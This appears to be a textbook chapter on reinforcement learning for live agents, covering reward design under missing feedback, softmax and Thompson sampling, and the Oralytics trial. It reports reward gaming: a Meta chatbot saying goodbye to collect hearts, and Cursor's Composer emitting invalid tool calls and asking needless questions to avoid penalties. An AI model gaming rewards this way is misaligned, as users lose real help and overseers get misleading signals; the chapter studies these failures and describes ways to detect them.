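Most customers ignore surveys, so the designer has to decide how to treat missing answers. Suppose that instructions solve 30% of help-desk customers' problems and a link solves 25%. Half of the customers who get instructions answer the survey, whether or not their problem was solved. Among those who get a link, half answer if their problem was solved, but only a fifth answer if it wasn't, because the rest have closed the chat in frustration. For every 100 links, the system receives 12.5 reports of success and 15 of failure. If it drops the unanswered surveys,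 the link appears to solve 45% of problems while instructions still appear to solve 30%, and the agent would learn to prefer the link even though it solves fewer problems.

Counting every unanswered survey as a failure gives 15% for instructions and 12.5% for the link. This ranks the two correctly, but only because satisfied customers in both groups answer equally often. It is safer to contact a random sample of the customers who did not answer and use their results to correct both estimates.

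*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a much sparser signal, the heart reactions that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, and the training data counted all the others as 0. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, then combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety to form the reward for training new versions of the chatbot. The predictor sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, since people seldom give them hearts. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety score to offset the bias.

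In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, or about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Sometimes it repeatedly said goodbye to a user whose message was unclear. People tend to send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye even without a pleasant conversation. Han and colleagues also found that this version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. With a third of the weight on hearts, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%.

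Equipment limits can also leave rewards unmeasured. The Oralytics designers considered scoring how evenly people brushed the four areas of the mouth, but left this out because the reading required the person to stand near the charging dock and was present in only about 82% of pilot sessions. For the readings they did use, *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes a rule that stores malformed or unavailable data points but keeps them out of updates.

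This rule protects the policy from corrupted numbers and is harmless if data go missing at random, but the toothbrush uploads its records only when the participant docks it properly. If people annoyed by prompts stopped docking it, the rule would remove the evidence that prompts annoy them. Replacing missing data with zeros would be no better, because zero is also a real result. Trella and colleagues recorded a brushing quality of zero at 47.7% of decision times in the trial.

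### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Cursor trained Composer on live use. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to emit invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and scoring them as negative examples.

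The update never uses discarded examples, so broken calls probably become more likely through the examples that remain. Each failed attempt with a valid call lowers the probability of valid calls on similar tasks, which raises the probability of a broken call because the probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1. The average score of the remaining examples can improve at the same time, because it no longer includes the hard tasks.

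The other loophole involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it did not write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question instead. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. Cursor's staff noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing edits had fallen steeply. They changed the reward function until the editing rate stabilised, though they have not published the new formula.

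Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But if Composer does nothing when a programmer asks for a change, the programmer still needs that change. The right score for inaction therefore depends on how much inaction hinders the user.

### Whether live users expose reward gaming

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward gaming more likely but also harder to get away with. It is more likely because an agent can exploit any weak point in the system that collects reactions and converts them into rewards. But while cheating in a simulator just produces a higher score, real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempt becomes something like a bug report. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want.

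The argument depends mostly on this condition, and Composer's reward did not meet it in either case. Users could see failed tool calls and missing edits, but the system deleted the evidence of the failed calls and did not penalize the missing edits. Cursor's staff caught the missing edits by watching a separate statistic. Meta's reward did record users' reactions, and users responded to the farewells with hearts.

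Live users help expose reward gaming only if they notice the fault and the reward records their objection. If a programmer accepts code with a hidden security flaw and keeps it for years, the agent still receives the full reward. In a live comparison, Cursor found that Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after live training and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These results suggest fewer visible faults, but they don't rule out hidden ones, because code with an unnoticed flaw also stays in place.

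### Checking a reward before release

Designers can find many of these faults with a log of randomly chosen actions and some arithmetic. Lee and colleagues include the comparison in the first step below among their checks. They treat passing only as a reason to run a live test.

1. Compare the reward with the outcome it stands for, action by action. If the actions with the highest average reward have the worst average outcomes, change the reward.

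2. Work out what the agent earns by doing nothing, failing visibly or delaying, especially on a task it will probably fail. Suppose the help-desk assistant earns 1 for a solved problem and −1 for an unsolved one. If it has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average. A blank reply beats that if silence counts as 0, a crash beats it if the system discards crashed sessions, and so does an endless series of questions if questions are free. The designer can score crashes and abandoned chats as −1 and charge a little for each question. The assistant also needs an acceptable way out. If passing the customer to a human costs 0.3, the assistant does best to do so whenever its chance of success is below 35%.

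3. Count the missing and discarded records separately for each action. If one action loses more records than the others, find out what happened in a random sample of them before training on the rest.

4. Follow a late success through the system. Check what value the record has before the success arrives, whether the success corrects it, and whether slow actions get the same chance to score as fast ones.

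5. Choose statistics that are not part of the reward, such as the share of chats that end in a question, and decide in advance what change in them will stop the updates.

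## Choosing an action from the current state

An agent that has learned how well each action works still needs a rule for choosing one. The simplest rule, greedy choice, takes the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the help-desk assistant makes one decision per customer and has learned that instructions solve 30% of problems, the link 25% and the question 10%. Under greedy choice, it sends everyone instructions. If its estimates are right, no other rule solves more problems on average.

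### Softmax and temperature

Many policies instead give each action a probability and make a random draw. The softmax rule derives the probabilities from the values:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The sum runs over all available actions b, and τ (tau) is the temperature, which controls how strongly the rule favours high values. At a temperature of 0.1, the three exponentials are e³, e²·⁵ and e¹, or about 20.1, 12.2 and 2.7. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 57% for instructions, 35% for the link and 8% for the question. At 0.02, they are about 92%, 8% and almost 0%. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) states that a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy choice and that the choice becomes uniformly random as the temperature rises without limit.

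Lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the number of problems solved per hundred customers from 26.7 to 29.6, close to the 30 that greedy choice achieves. But the assistant then learns much less about its other replies. With 1,000 customers a day, it sends the question about 78 times a day at 0.1 and about once every 24 days at 0.02, so at 0.02 it could take years to detect that the question had started to work better.

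A low temperature also makes the agent depend more on its estimates. If the assistant overrates the link by 5 percentage points, the odds of sending the link instead of instructions are multiplied by 1.6 at a temperature of 0.1 and by 12 at 0.02. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) describes softmax as a hedge against relying entirely on the action that looks best.

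The effect of a softmax temperature depends on the scale of the rewards. Cursor Tab's illustrative rewards of 0.75 and −0.25 set the same 25% threshold for showing a suggestion as rewards of 3 and −1. But at a temperature of 0.1, a softmax agent would show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance 82% of the time under the first pair and 99.8% of the time under the second. To keep the same behavior, a designer who rescales the rewards has to rescale the temperature by the same factor.

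Softmax doesn't account for how many trials each estimate is based on, so it cannot direct exploration toward the least-tried actions. It also gives every action a nonzero probability, so the designer has to remove forbidden actions before the calculation.

### Actions that do not fit on a list

A motor's torque can take any value within a range, so an agent cannot compare all the options one by one. Instead, the policy often outputs a mean and a spread, and the torque is drawn from the bell curve they define. With a mean of 1.2 newton-metres and a spread of 0.3, about two-thirds of the draws fall between 0.9 and 1.5. Like the temperature, the spread controls how random the choice is. As it shrinks to zero, the agent applies the mean every time.

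This design has two problems. If the motor cannot exceed 1.5 newton-metres, it cuts about 16% of the draws to exactly 1.5, so the log has to keep the original draw for the recorded probability to be right. A bell curve also has only one peak, so a drone that could pass a tree on the left or on the right may end up with a mean that points at the trunk. Designers can combine several curves or divide the range into steps, but with ten steps per joint, a robot arm with seven joints has ten million possible actions.

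In ride matching, the difficulty is instead that the agent makes many choices at once and they constrain each other. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example from Lyft. Driver B is two minutes from the first rider and driver A is three minutes away. A second rider then appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. Matching the first rider with the nearer driver, B, leads to 12 minutes of driving in total, while the opposite assignment takes 8.

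Lyft therefore collects requests for a few seconds and solves them together. It gives each possible pair of rider i and driver j a score w, and looks for the assignment that makes the total as large as possible:

maximise Σ wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is 1 if the system makes the match and 0 if it doesn't, and each rider and each driver can appear in at most one match. A hundred riders and a hundred drivers can be paired in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways, but the system needs only 10,000 scores, one for each possible match. A standard algorithm such as the Hungarian method then finds the best assignment without trying them all. This approach assumes that the value of an assignment is the sum of the scores of its matches, so two drivers heading for the same quiet suburb are each scored as if they would be the only driver there.

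### Looking ahead

An agent with a model of its environment, a program that predicts the next state and reward, can work out the consequences of an action before taking it. In the longer help-desk conversation, the agent would open with the question because it predicts that the next reply will solve half of the remaining problems. An inaccurate prediction can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. If the next reply actually solved fewer than about 25% of those problems, instructions would be the better opening.

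The number of possible futures grows quickly with each step. With three possible replies per turn, there are 81 sequences of four replies and 59,049 sequences of ten, before counting what customers might answer. Agents therefore usually search only a few steps ahead and then add the learned value of the state they would reach. Lyft looks one trip ahead when it scores a pair, adding the discounted value of the driver's destination to the fare. After each real action, the agent can observe what happened and search again, so that errors in the model do not accumulate over the whole sequence.

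Searching also takes time, and the environment keeps changing while the agent searches. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) compares language-model agents that respond quickly with agents that plan at length, in three games that keep running while the agent plans. An agent that did both at once outperformed either kind alone as the games became harder and faster.

### Declining to act

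Doing nothing is also an action and needs its own value. Lyft's system can leave a rider unmatched until the next batch, when a better driver may be available, and it can reject a request. Cursor Tab learned from its reward when not to show a suggestion.

Another approach is to put a separate filter in front of the policy. Jackson and colleagues recount that Parth Thakkar found one in GitHub Copilot in 2022. A small statistical model computed a score from 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. An operator can change a filter's threshold by editing one number, whereas changing Tab's requires retraining it with a different reward. But Tab can use everything its network has learned about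 code to decide whether to show a suggestion.

### How a language model picks an action

A language model builds its actions from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a softmax with a temperature turns the scores into probabilities. The model samples one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It writes tool calls the same way, producing the tool's name and arguments token by token, and the surrounding software runs the finished call. The probability of the whole action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

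Raising the temperature varies the wording but may not change the plan. "Restart the program" and "close the app and open it again" share few words but give the same advice. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives an example of the reverse. An agent that decides to open a wooden box instead of a wooden door changes only one token of its command, but it ends up in a different situation.

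In one study, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, chose 500 times among slot-machine arms with different odds. The model never chose the best arm in the second half of the run in 18 of 20 runs at temperature 0 and 17 of 20 at temperature 1. At temperature 1.5 it chose the best arm at least once in the second half of every run, but it also produced more invalid answers. The study's own method prompts the model for a list of different actions, scores each complete action by how probable it is and how even its token probabilities are, and applies a softmax to those scores. Its regret was 28.7, compared with 34.6 at temperature 1.5 and 17.6 for a classical algorithm that keeps count of the results.

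The advantage over a well-chosen temperature was modest in that test but larger in a set of text-based cooking games, where another small model's score rose from 31% with ordinary prompting to 46% with the method. Part of this gain may come from a simpler rule in the method, which discards any action the agent has already tried in the same situation. The scores also reflect the probabilities the model assigns, which are a poor guide to which actions earn a reward.

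*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) also rejects raising the temperature as the fix for training attempts that are too similar. Its method starts the attempts from several plausible first tokens and samples normally after that. Developers can't always adjust the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets it to anything but the default. To get different plans from such a model, developers have to ask for several and choose among them in their own software.

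### Values that win because they are too high

Choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions whose estimates happen to be too high, which is called maximisation bias. If the help-desk team adds three new replies, each with a true success rate of 30%, and tries each one on ten customers, the best-looking reply will show a success rate of 42% on average. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) explains the bias by writing each estimate as the true value plus an error. Even if the errors average zero, the largest estimate tends to be one with a positive error.

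The bias can cause bad choices as well as inflated forecasts. If an established reply is known to solve 35% of problems, there is still a 73% chance that at least one of the new replies will appear to solve 40% or more and displace it. A frozen policy will not correct this mistake, but an assistant that keeps learning will, because it continues to send the overrated reply and learns from its failures.

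In longer sequences of actions, the error can spread before experience corrects it. Q-learning estimates an action's value partly from the highest estimate in the next state, so an overestimate there also inflates the estimates for actions that lead to that state. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) demonstrates this with a game in which going right ends play and going left leads to one of several further states. Neither first move earns a reward, but early in training the maximisation bias makes the agent very likely to go left.

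One remedy is to use separate data for choosing the best action and for estimating its value. The help-desk team could choose the best of the three new replies from the first five trials of each and take its success rate from the other five, which would give 30% on average. When the true values differ, this method tends to underestimate the highest one, as *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) points out, because an inferior action sometimes looks best in the first half of the data.

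Double DQN, a widely used version of double Q-learning for neural networks, selects the highest-valued action with the current network and estimates its value with an older copy, so the two still share some errors. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two value estimates on different samples of experience. Their agent overestimated action values less than Double DQN and outperformed it in 47 of 57 Atari games.

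An operator can detect the bias by comparing the predicted values of the chosen actions with the rewards that followed. If the predictions are consistently higher, especially for actions with few trials, the agent is probably choosing actions because it overestimates their values.

### A state that is out of date or wrong

A good policy can still fail if the situation changes before it acts. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. One agent succeeded 96% of the time when the task stayed open until it responded. When the task moved on while the agent was choosing an action, its success rate fell to 29%, although it received the same images on the same schedule.

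In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, the agent had to click a moving balloon. At higher speeds it always missed, because it aimed at where it had first seen the balloon. When the software kept the decision to click but took the position from the latest image, success rose to 100% with no change in thinking time. Chen and Wang designed their five tasks to provoke such failures, so the figures don't measure how common the failures are in ordinary use. Refreshing the position would not help if the target changed after the agent had committed to the click, or if the click arrived too late, and in those cases the click would need to be delivered faster.

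If the right action may change, the agent has to reconsider its plan. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) lets the agent do this by adding each new observation to the model's input while the model is still reasoning.

Missing data can be easier to handle than wrong data. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, report that the Oralytics algorithm lost the connection to its database three times while it was choosing prompts. Each time, a fallback sent prompts with a probability of 0.5. In MiWaves, a similar trial that aimed to reduce cannabis use, staff removed some fraudulent participants on the first day, but the algorithm did not receive this information and gave some people the treatment it had chosen for others. This kind of error is harder to detect because a state that belongs to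 the wrong person looks normal, whereas a lost connection triggers an error message. Each input therefore needs a timestamp and a record of whom it belongs to, which the software can check before it acts.

### When training and serving disagree

Language models often run on one system to serve users and on another to train. The two systems can compute different probabilities from identical weights because computers round numbers, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. Results can also vary within a single system. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a model answered the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts because the server's changing workload altered how it grouped its calculations.

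The differences are usually tiny, but they can ruin learning. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares training runs that differ only in whether the two systems match exactly. The reward peaked at 0.57 and then fell to 0.26 with an ordinary serving system, but reached 0.75 with a matching one. The average gap between the two sets of probabilities can be a poor warning sign. In one run of a smaller model, the gap stayed almost flat while the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40.

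Sampling settings also cause a mismatch. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely options, up to a chosen share of the total probability, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With help-desk probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%, a 90% cutoff drops the question and raises the probability of instructions from 57% to 62%. A log that records 57% is wrong, and so is every later estimate that divides by it. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the serving system to report the distribution it sampled from. Engineers can then recompute the probabilities for a sample of logged decisions on the training system and check both the largest differences and the average.

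## Deciding when to try an uncertain action

An agent that keeps learning usually has to give up some reward to explore. Exploration rules differ in how much reward the agent gives up and which actions it explores.

Regret measures how much a rule gives up. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, show that the regret after n decisions is

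Σ Δⱼ E[Tⱼ(n)]

Δⱼ is the gap between the average reward of the best action and that of action j, and E[Tⱼ(n)] is the average number of times the rule takes action j. On the help desk, where instructions solve 30% of problems, the link 25% and the question 10%, each link adds 0.05 to the regret and each question adds 0.20. After 400 links and 100 questions, the regret is 40 solved problems, however many instructions the assistant has sent. The assistant can't calculate this because it doesn't know the true rates, so regret is mainly useful for comparing rules in proofs and simulations.

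Over a long deployment, the growth of regret matters more than its size in the first week. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that greedy choice generally has linear regret, because the best action can do badly on its first trial and never be tried again. The agent then loses about the same amount every day. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that if a rule is to perform well whatever the success rates are, its regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of decisions. For the three help-desk replies, their formula gives a minimum of about 23 lost problems for each tenfold increase in customers, once the number of customers is large.

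### Exploring at a fixed rate

The simplest rule that keeps the agent exploring is epsilon-greedy. With probability ε (epsilon), the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the help desk sets ε to 10% and already knows that instructions are best. In 10,000 decisions, it makes about 1,000 random choices, split about evenly among the three replies. Sending links instead of instructions leaves about 17 more problems unsolved, and asking questions leaves about 67 more, for a total of about 83 (the two parts are rounded).

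Most of that loss comes from asking the question, which the assistant already knows is a poor choice. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) calls the rule fundamentally inefficient because it does not steer exploration towards the better actions. The assistant also loses 83 problems in every 10,000 decisions, so its regret again grows linearly.

The obvious repair is to lower ε over time. Auer and colleagues prove that regret grows only logarithmically if the chance of a random choice at decision n is

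εₙ = cK/(d²n)

or 1 where the formula gives more than 1. K is the number of actions, c is a constant that should be above about 5 for the guarantee, and d must be no larger than the gap between the best action and the second best. With three replies and a gap of 0.05, the help desk would choose at random for at least the first 6,000 customers, which would cost about 500 solved problems. The designer also has to know the gap in advance, although finding it is part of the agent's job. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) warns that performance degrades quickly when d is not a close estimate.

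*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) analyses a schedule that doesn't need this knowledge. It sets ε to the cube root of K ln(t)/t at decision t. With three replies (K = 3), ε is 14% at the 10,000th decision and 3.5% at the millionth. But the schedule's guarantee is weaker, because regret can grow as fast as t^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Although a fixed ε is wasteful, it gives every action a known probability of at least ε/K, here 3.3%, so engineers can use the log to estimate how other policies would have performed.

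### Upper confidence bounds

A more selective approach adds a bonus to the estimates that rest on the least evidence. UCB1, the upper confidence bound rule that Auer and colleagues introduced, tries each action once and from then on takes the one with the highest value of

x̄ⱼ + √(2 ln n / nⱼ)

x̄ⱼ is the average reward of action j so far, nⱼ is the number of times the agent has taken that action, and n is the total number of decisions. An action's bonus shrinks each time the agent takes it and grows slowly while the agent takes other actions.

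Suppose an established reply has solved 30 problems in 100 trials and a new one has solved 2 in 10. Greedy choice sends the established reply, because 30% is more than 20%. UCB1 adds a bonus of 0.31 to the established reply's success rate and 0.97 to the new one's, so it sends the new reply, which scores 1.17 against 0.61. If the new reply continued to solve 20% of problems, UCB1 would send it to the next 48 customers before switching back to the established reply.

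No success rate can be 1.17, so the bound is plainly cautious. It has to be, because it assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each action's average reward never changes. Auer and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the regret is at most

8 Σ (ln n)/Δⱼ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δⱼ

where the first sum leaves out the best action and π is the ordinary number 3.14. For the help desk, this is about 200 ln n, or 1,840 lost problems after 10,000 decisions. Choosing at random throughout would lose only 833. The ceiling drops below the running cost of 10% random exploration after about 300,000 decisions, which would take the help desk ten months at 1,000 customers a day. UCB1 usually does much better than its ceiling. If results always matched their averages, it would lose about 155 problems in the first 10,000 decisions.

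Auer and colleagues also compared rules in simulations of 100,000 decisions. Epsilon-greedy with the best decay rate outperformed the other rules on most of their seven problems, but it deteriorated rapidly when badly tuned, and no single setting suited all seven. A variant called UCB1-TUNED, which accounts for the observed variance of the rewards, did about as well in most cases without that tuning, but the researchers could not prove a regret bound for it.

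UCB1 has two drawbacks in a live system. If the assistant updates overnight, the scores stay the same all day, and all 1,000 of the next day's customers get the same reply. The rule also makes no random choices, so every action it did not take had zero probability, and the log cannot be used to estimate how a policy that chose differently would have performed.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling, avoids both drawbacks by choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. To do this, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's success rate. For each decision, it draws one rate from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw.

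When outcomes are successes and failures, the agent's belief about each success rate is usually a beta distribution. If the agent starts by treating all rates as equally likely, its belief after s successes and f failures is Beta(s + 1, f + 1). The established reply, with 30 successes in 100 trials, has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. The new reply, with 2 in 10, has a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The new reply has the higher draw 32% of the time, so about a third of customers would get it. Its share would fall to about 5% if its record reached 20 successes in 100 trials, and rise to about 93% if it reached 40 in 100.

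William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for assigning treatments in medical trials. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) describes it as a heuristic that, like the upper-confidence rules, did not come from a standard principle of optimisation. Almost eighty years after Thompson's proposal, Agrawal and Goyal proved the first logarithmic bound on its regret in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011), and later work showed that it essentially reaches Lai and Robbins's minimum. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) adds a bound of order √(NT ln T) for N actions and T decisions. This bound holds however close the actions are in average reward, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows.

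These results also assume fixed success rates, and the proofs start from simple beliefs such as the uniform one. Starting the agent with a strong, mistaken belief can suppress exploration for a long time. If the assistant began as though it had seen the link fail 1,000 times, the link would almost never have the highest draw.

### When the right action depends on the user

So far, each reply has had one success rate for all users. When the agent also sees a state, it can apply the same rules to a model that predicts the reward from the state and the action. With Thompson sampling, the agent draws one complete set of model parameters and takes the action that the model then predicts is best for the current user. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the probability of choosing an action as the share of plausible parameter settings under which that action is optimal.

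LinUCB is the corresponding upper-confidence rule for linear models. It describes the user by a list of numbers, x, and gives action a the score

xᵀθ̂ₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted reward, where θ̂ₐ is the learned weights for that action. Aₐ summarises the users for whom the agent has already taken the action, and α sets the size of the bonus. If x records only whether a customer uses Windows or a Mac, the bonus becomes α/√(1 + m), where m is the number of customers with that system who have received the reply. Once 399 Windows customers and 3 Mac customers have received it, the bonus is 0.05α for Windows and 0.5α for Mac, so the agent keeps testing the reply only on Mac users.

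Lihong Li, Wei Chu, John Langford and Robert Schapire introduced LinUCB in 2010 to choose featured stories for Yahoo's front page. They tested it on a log of more than 33 million events in which Yahoo had picked stories at random, counting only the events where LinUCB chose the story the visitor had seen. LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored who the visitor was. Because the test used logged data, it did not show how visitors would react to a site that LinUCB ran.

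Differences between users can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. If instructions look best for Windows customers and the link looks best for Mac customers, a greedy assistant keeps learning about both. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi prove in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that greedy choice between two actions can achieve logarithmic regret if users vary enough and a linear model fits the rewards. The argument fails for an action that looks worse for every kind of user. If the first trials of the question go badly with both groups, a greedy assistant stops asking it.

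A large number of actions can help in a similar way. With hundreds of possible replies, several will probably be nearly as good as the best, so the agent loses little if bad luck leads it to abandon one of them. A help desk with only three replies doesn't have this protection. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) uses the benefit of having many actions to prove that greedy choice can have sublinear regret, and finds it highly competitive over short periods. For 10,000 decisions, the formula in one of its proofs requires about 600 actions.

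### Measuring what exploration is worth

An ordinary A/B test tends to undervalue exploration. Suppose half of a video platform's users get a recommender that explores and the other half get a greedy one. If both recommenders learn from the same records, the greedy group benefits from every good video discovered through exploration, but only the exploring group is shown the bad videos tried along the way.

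Yi Su and colleagues at Google report in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that standard tests of exploration often show neutral or negative effects on engagement. They divided the videos as well as the users, so that one group's discoveries could not help the other. In live experiments on a large short-video platform, exploration increased the number of videos that found an audience, and further experiments linked a larger stock of such videos to a better long-term experience for users. The argument for exploration depends on combining these two results. It also depends on new videos arriving constantly, because an agent with a short, fixed list of actions has much less to discover.

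### When the best action changes

All the regret guarantees above assume that success rates stay the same. Suppose instructions have solved 30% of 9,000 problems when a software redesign cuts their success rate to 15%. A plain average of all results takes another 4,500 trials to fall below the link's 25%. An average of the latest 1,000 trials takes only about 330. A discounted average, which multiplies the weight of every earlier result by 0.999 with each new result, takes about 400. The averages that react faster are also noisier, with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points for an average of 1,000 trials, compared with 0.5 points for an average of 9,000.

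Forgetting matters more when the change affects an action that the agent has stopped taking. If the link improves from 25% to 40% while the assistant sends only instructions, its results don't show the improvement. UCB1 eventually tries the link again, but the link's bonus grows so slowly that this can take a very long time. If the assistant discounts old trials by their age, its count for the link shrinks, the bonus rises, and the assistant soon tries the link again.

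The same idea works for Thompson sampling. Suppose the link has succeeded in 25 of 100 trials, and the agent knows that instructions succeed 30% of the time. Thompson sampling then draws a success rate above 30% for the link about 15% of the time. If discounting reduces the link's record to the equivalent of 5 successes in 20 trials, that share rises to 36%.

An agent that forgets this way never finishes exploring, so its regret keeps growing in proportion to time even if nothing changes. The designer therefore has to match the window or the discount to the expected speed of change. If the window is much shorter than the time between changes, the agent keeps wasting actions relearning what it already knew.

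### Exploring over a sequence of actions

Random choices at single steps rarely produce a sensible experiment. Suppose a rare software fault takes three diagnostic questions in a row to find, and the first two bring no reward. An epsilon-greedy assistant with ε at 10% asks a particular question that it rates as inferior once in 30 decisions, so it would ask all three in only one conversation out of 27,000.

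Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, extend Thompson sampling to such problems. At the start of each episode, the agent uses its beliefs to draw one complete model of how states follow one another and what rewards they bring. It computes the best policy for that model and follows it until the episode ends. If the assistant believes there is a 5% chance that asking three questions is the best approach, it asks all three in about one conversation in 20.

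Osband and colleagues prove that the expected regret is of order τS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors, where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. This regret is averaged over the environments that the agent's starting beliefs allow. The result requires episodes of known length and a model small enough to solve. A free-form conversation has no fixed length and no short list of states, so the guarantee doesn't apply there, though a designer can still use the idea of committing to one plan.

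### The Oralytics trial

The Oralytics team had to adapt Thompson sampling to a deployment that produced little data per person and whose records would later be used for research. The deployment ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Twice a day during each participant's 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send a brushing prompt, for a total of 11,060 decisions but only 140 per person. About five people joined every two weeks, so later participants started with a policy that had already been updated with data from earlier ones.

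Trella and colleagues kept the model small for this reason. It predicts the advantage of sending a prompt as a weighted sum of a constant and four facts: the time of day, the person's recent brushing quality, the share of recent occasions with a prompt, and whether the person opened the app the day before. The algorithm keeps a normal distribution over the weights and updates it every Sunday from all participants' records, without discounting old ones.

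Before the trial, the team set the starting beliefs about the advantage of sending a prompt, measured in seconds of brushing like the reward. The expected advantage was 53 seconds for someone who had opened the app the day before and zero for someone who had not, both with wide uncertainty. If a participant's other measurements that morning were in the middle of their scales, ordinary Thompson sampling would have sent a prompt with a probability of about 82% in the first case and 50% in the second. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* describes an earlier study that the designers also drew on, which tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days.

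Pooling everyone's records was a compromise, because a separate policy for each person could eventually fit that person better. Trella and colleagues tested the decision again after the trial, in a simulation built from the records of 72 participants. Pooling gave an average brushing quality of 69.7 seconds, and separate policies gave 69.4. The difference is too small to matter for dental health, which suggests that pooling did no harm on average, even though participants responded differently from one another.

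The biggest departure from the textbook was in how the algorithm turned its beliefs into a probability:

π = E[ρ(advantage)]

The average is over the weights that are plausible under the algorithm's model. In ordinary Thompson sampling, ρ is 1 if the advantage is positive and 0 otherwise, so π is the probability that a prompt helps. Oralytics replaced this jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth S-shaped curve whose lower limit is above 0 and whose upper limit is below 1.

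The smooth curve makes the trial easier to replicate. Suppose prompts have no effect, and the algorithm makes its first update after a period of coin-flip decisions. With weak starting beliefs, the calculated probability that prompts help is then about as likely to be near 10% as near 90%, whether the trial has 80 participants or 80,000. Without the smooth curve, one run of the trial would prompt people often and another rarely. With it, π settles at the same middle value in every run as evidence accumulates.

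*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows that a standard estimate of the treatment effect can be positive in some repetitions of a trial and negative in others. This can happen even in simple settings, if the algorithm's model is wrong or people's responses change over time, and recruiting more participants does not fix it. Epsilon-greedy can have the same problem, because a tiny difference between two estimates determines which action is chosen nearly all the time. Smoothing the action probabilities loses little reward, since it changes them most when the two actions are almost equally good.

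The limits on π ensure that the records contain both prompts and decisions not to prompt across all kinds of situations. Trella and colleagues wanted this variety so that the algorithm could keep learning and researchers could measure the effect of prompts with enough statistical power. Their early simulations used limits of 0.1 and 0.9. The related MiWaves trial on cannabis use used 0.2 and 0.8, according to *reBandit* (2024). With those limits, 140 decisions would include, on average, at least 28 prompts and at least 28 decisions not to prompt. Oralytics staff checked by hand that the probabilities stayed within their limits, while MiWaves used automatic software checks. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that neither trial's checks found a violation.

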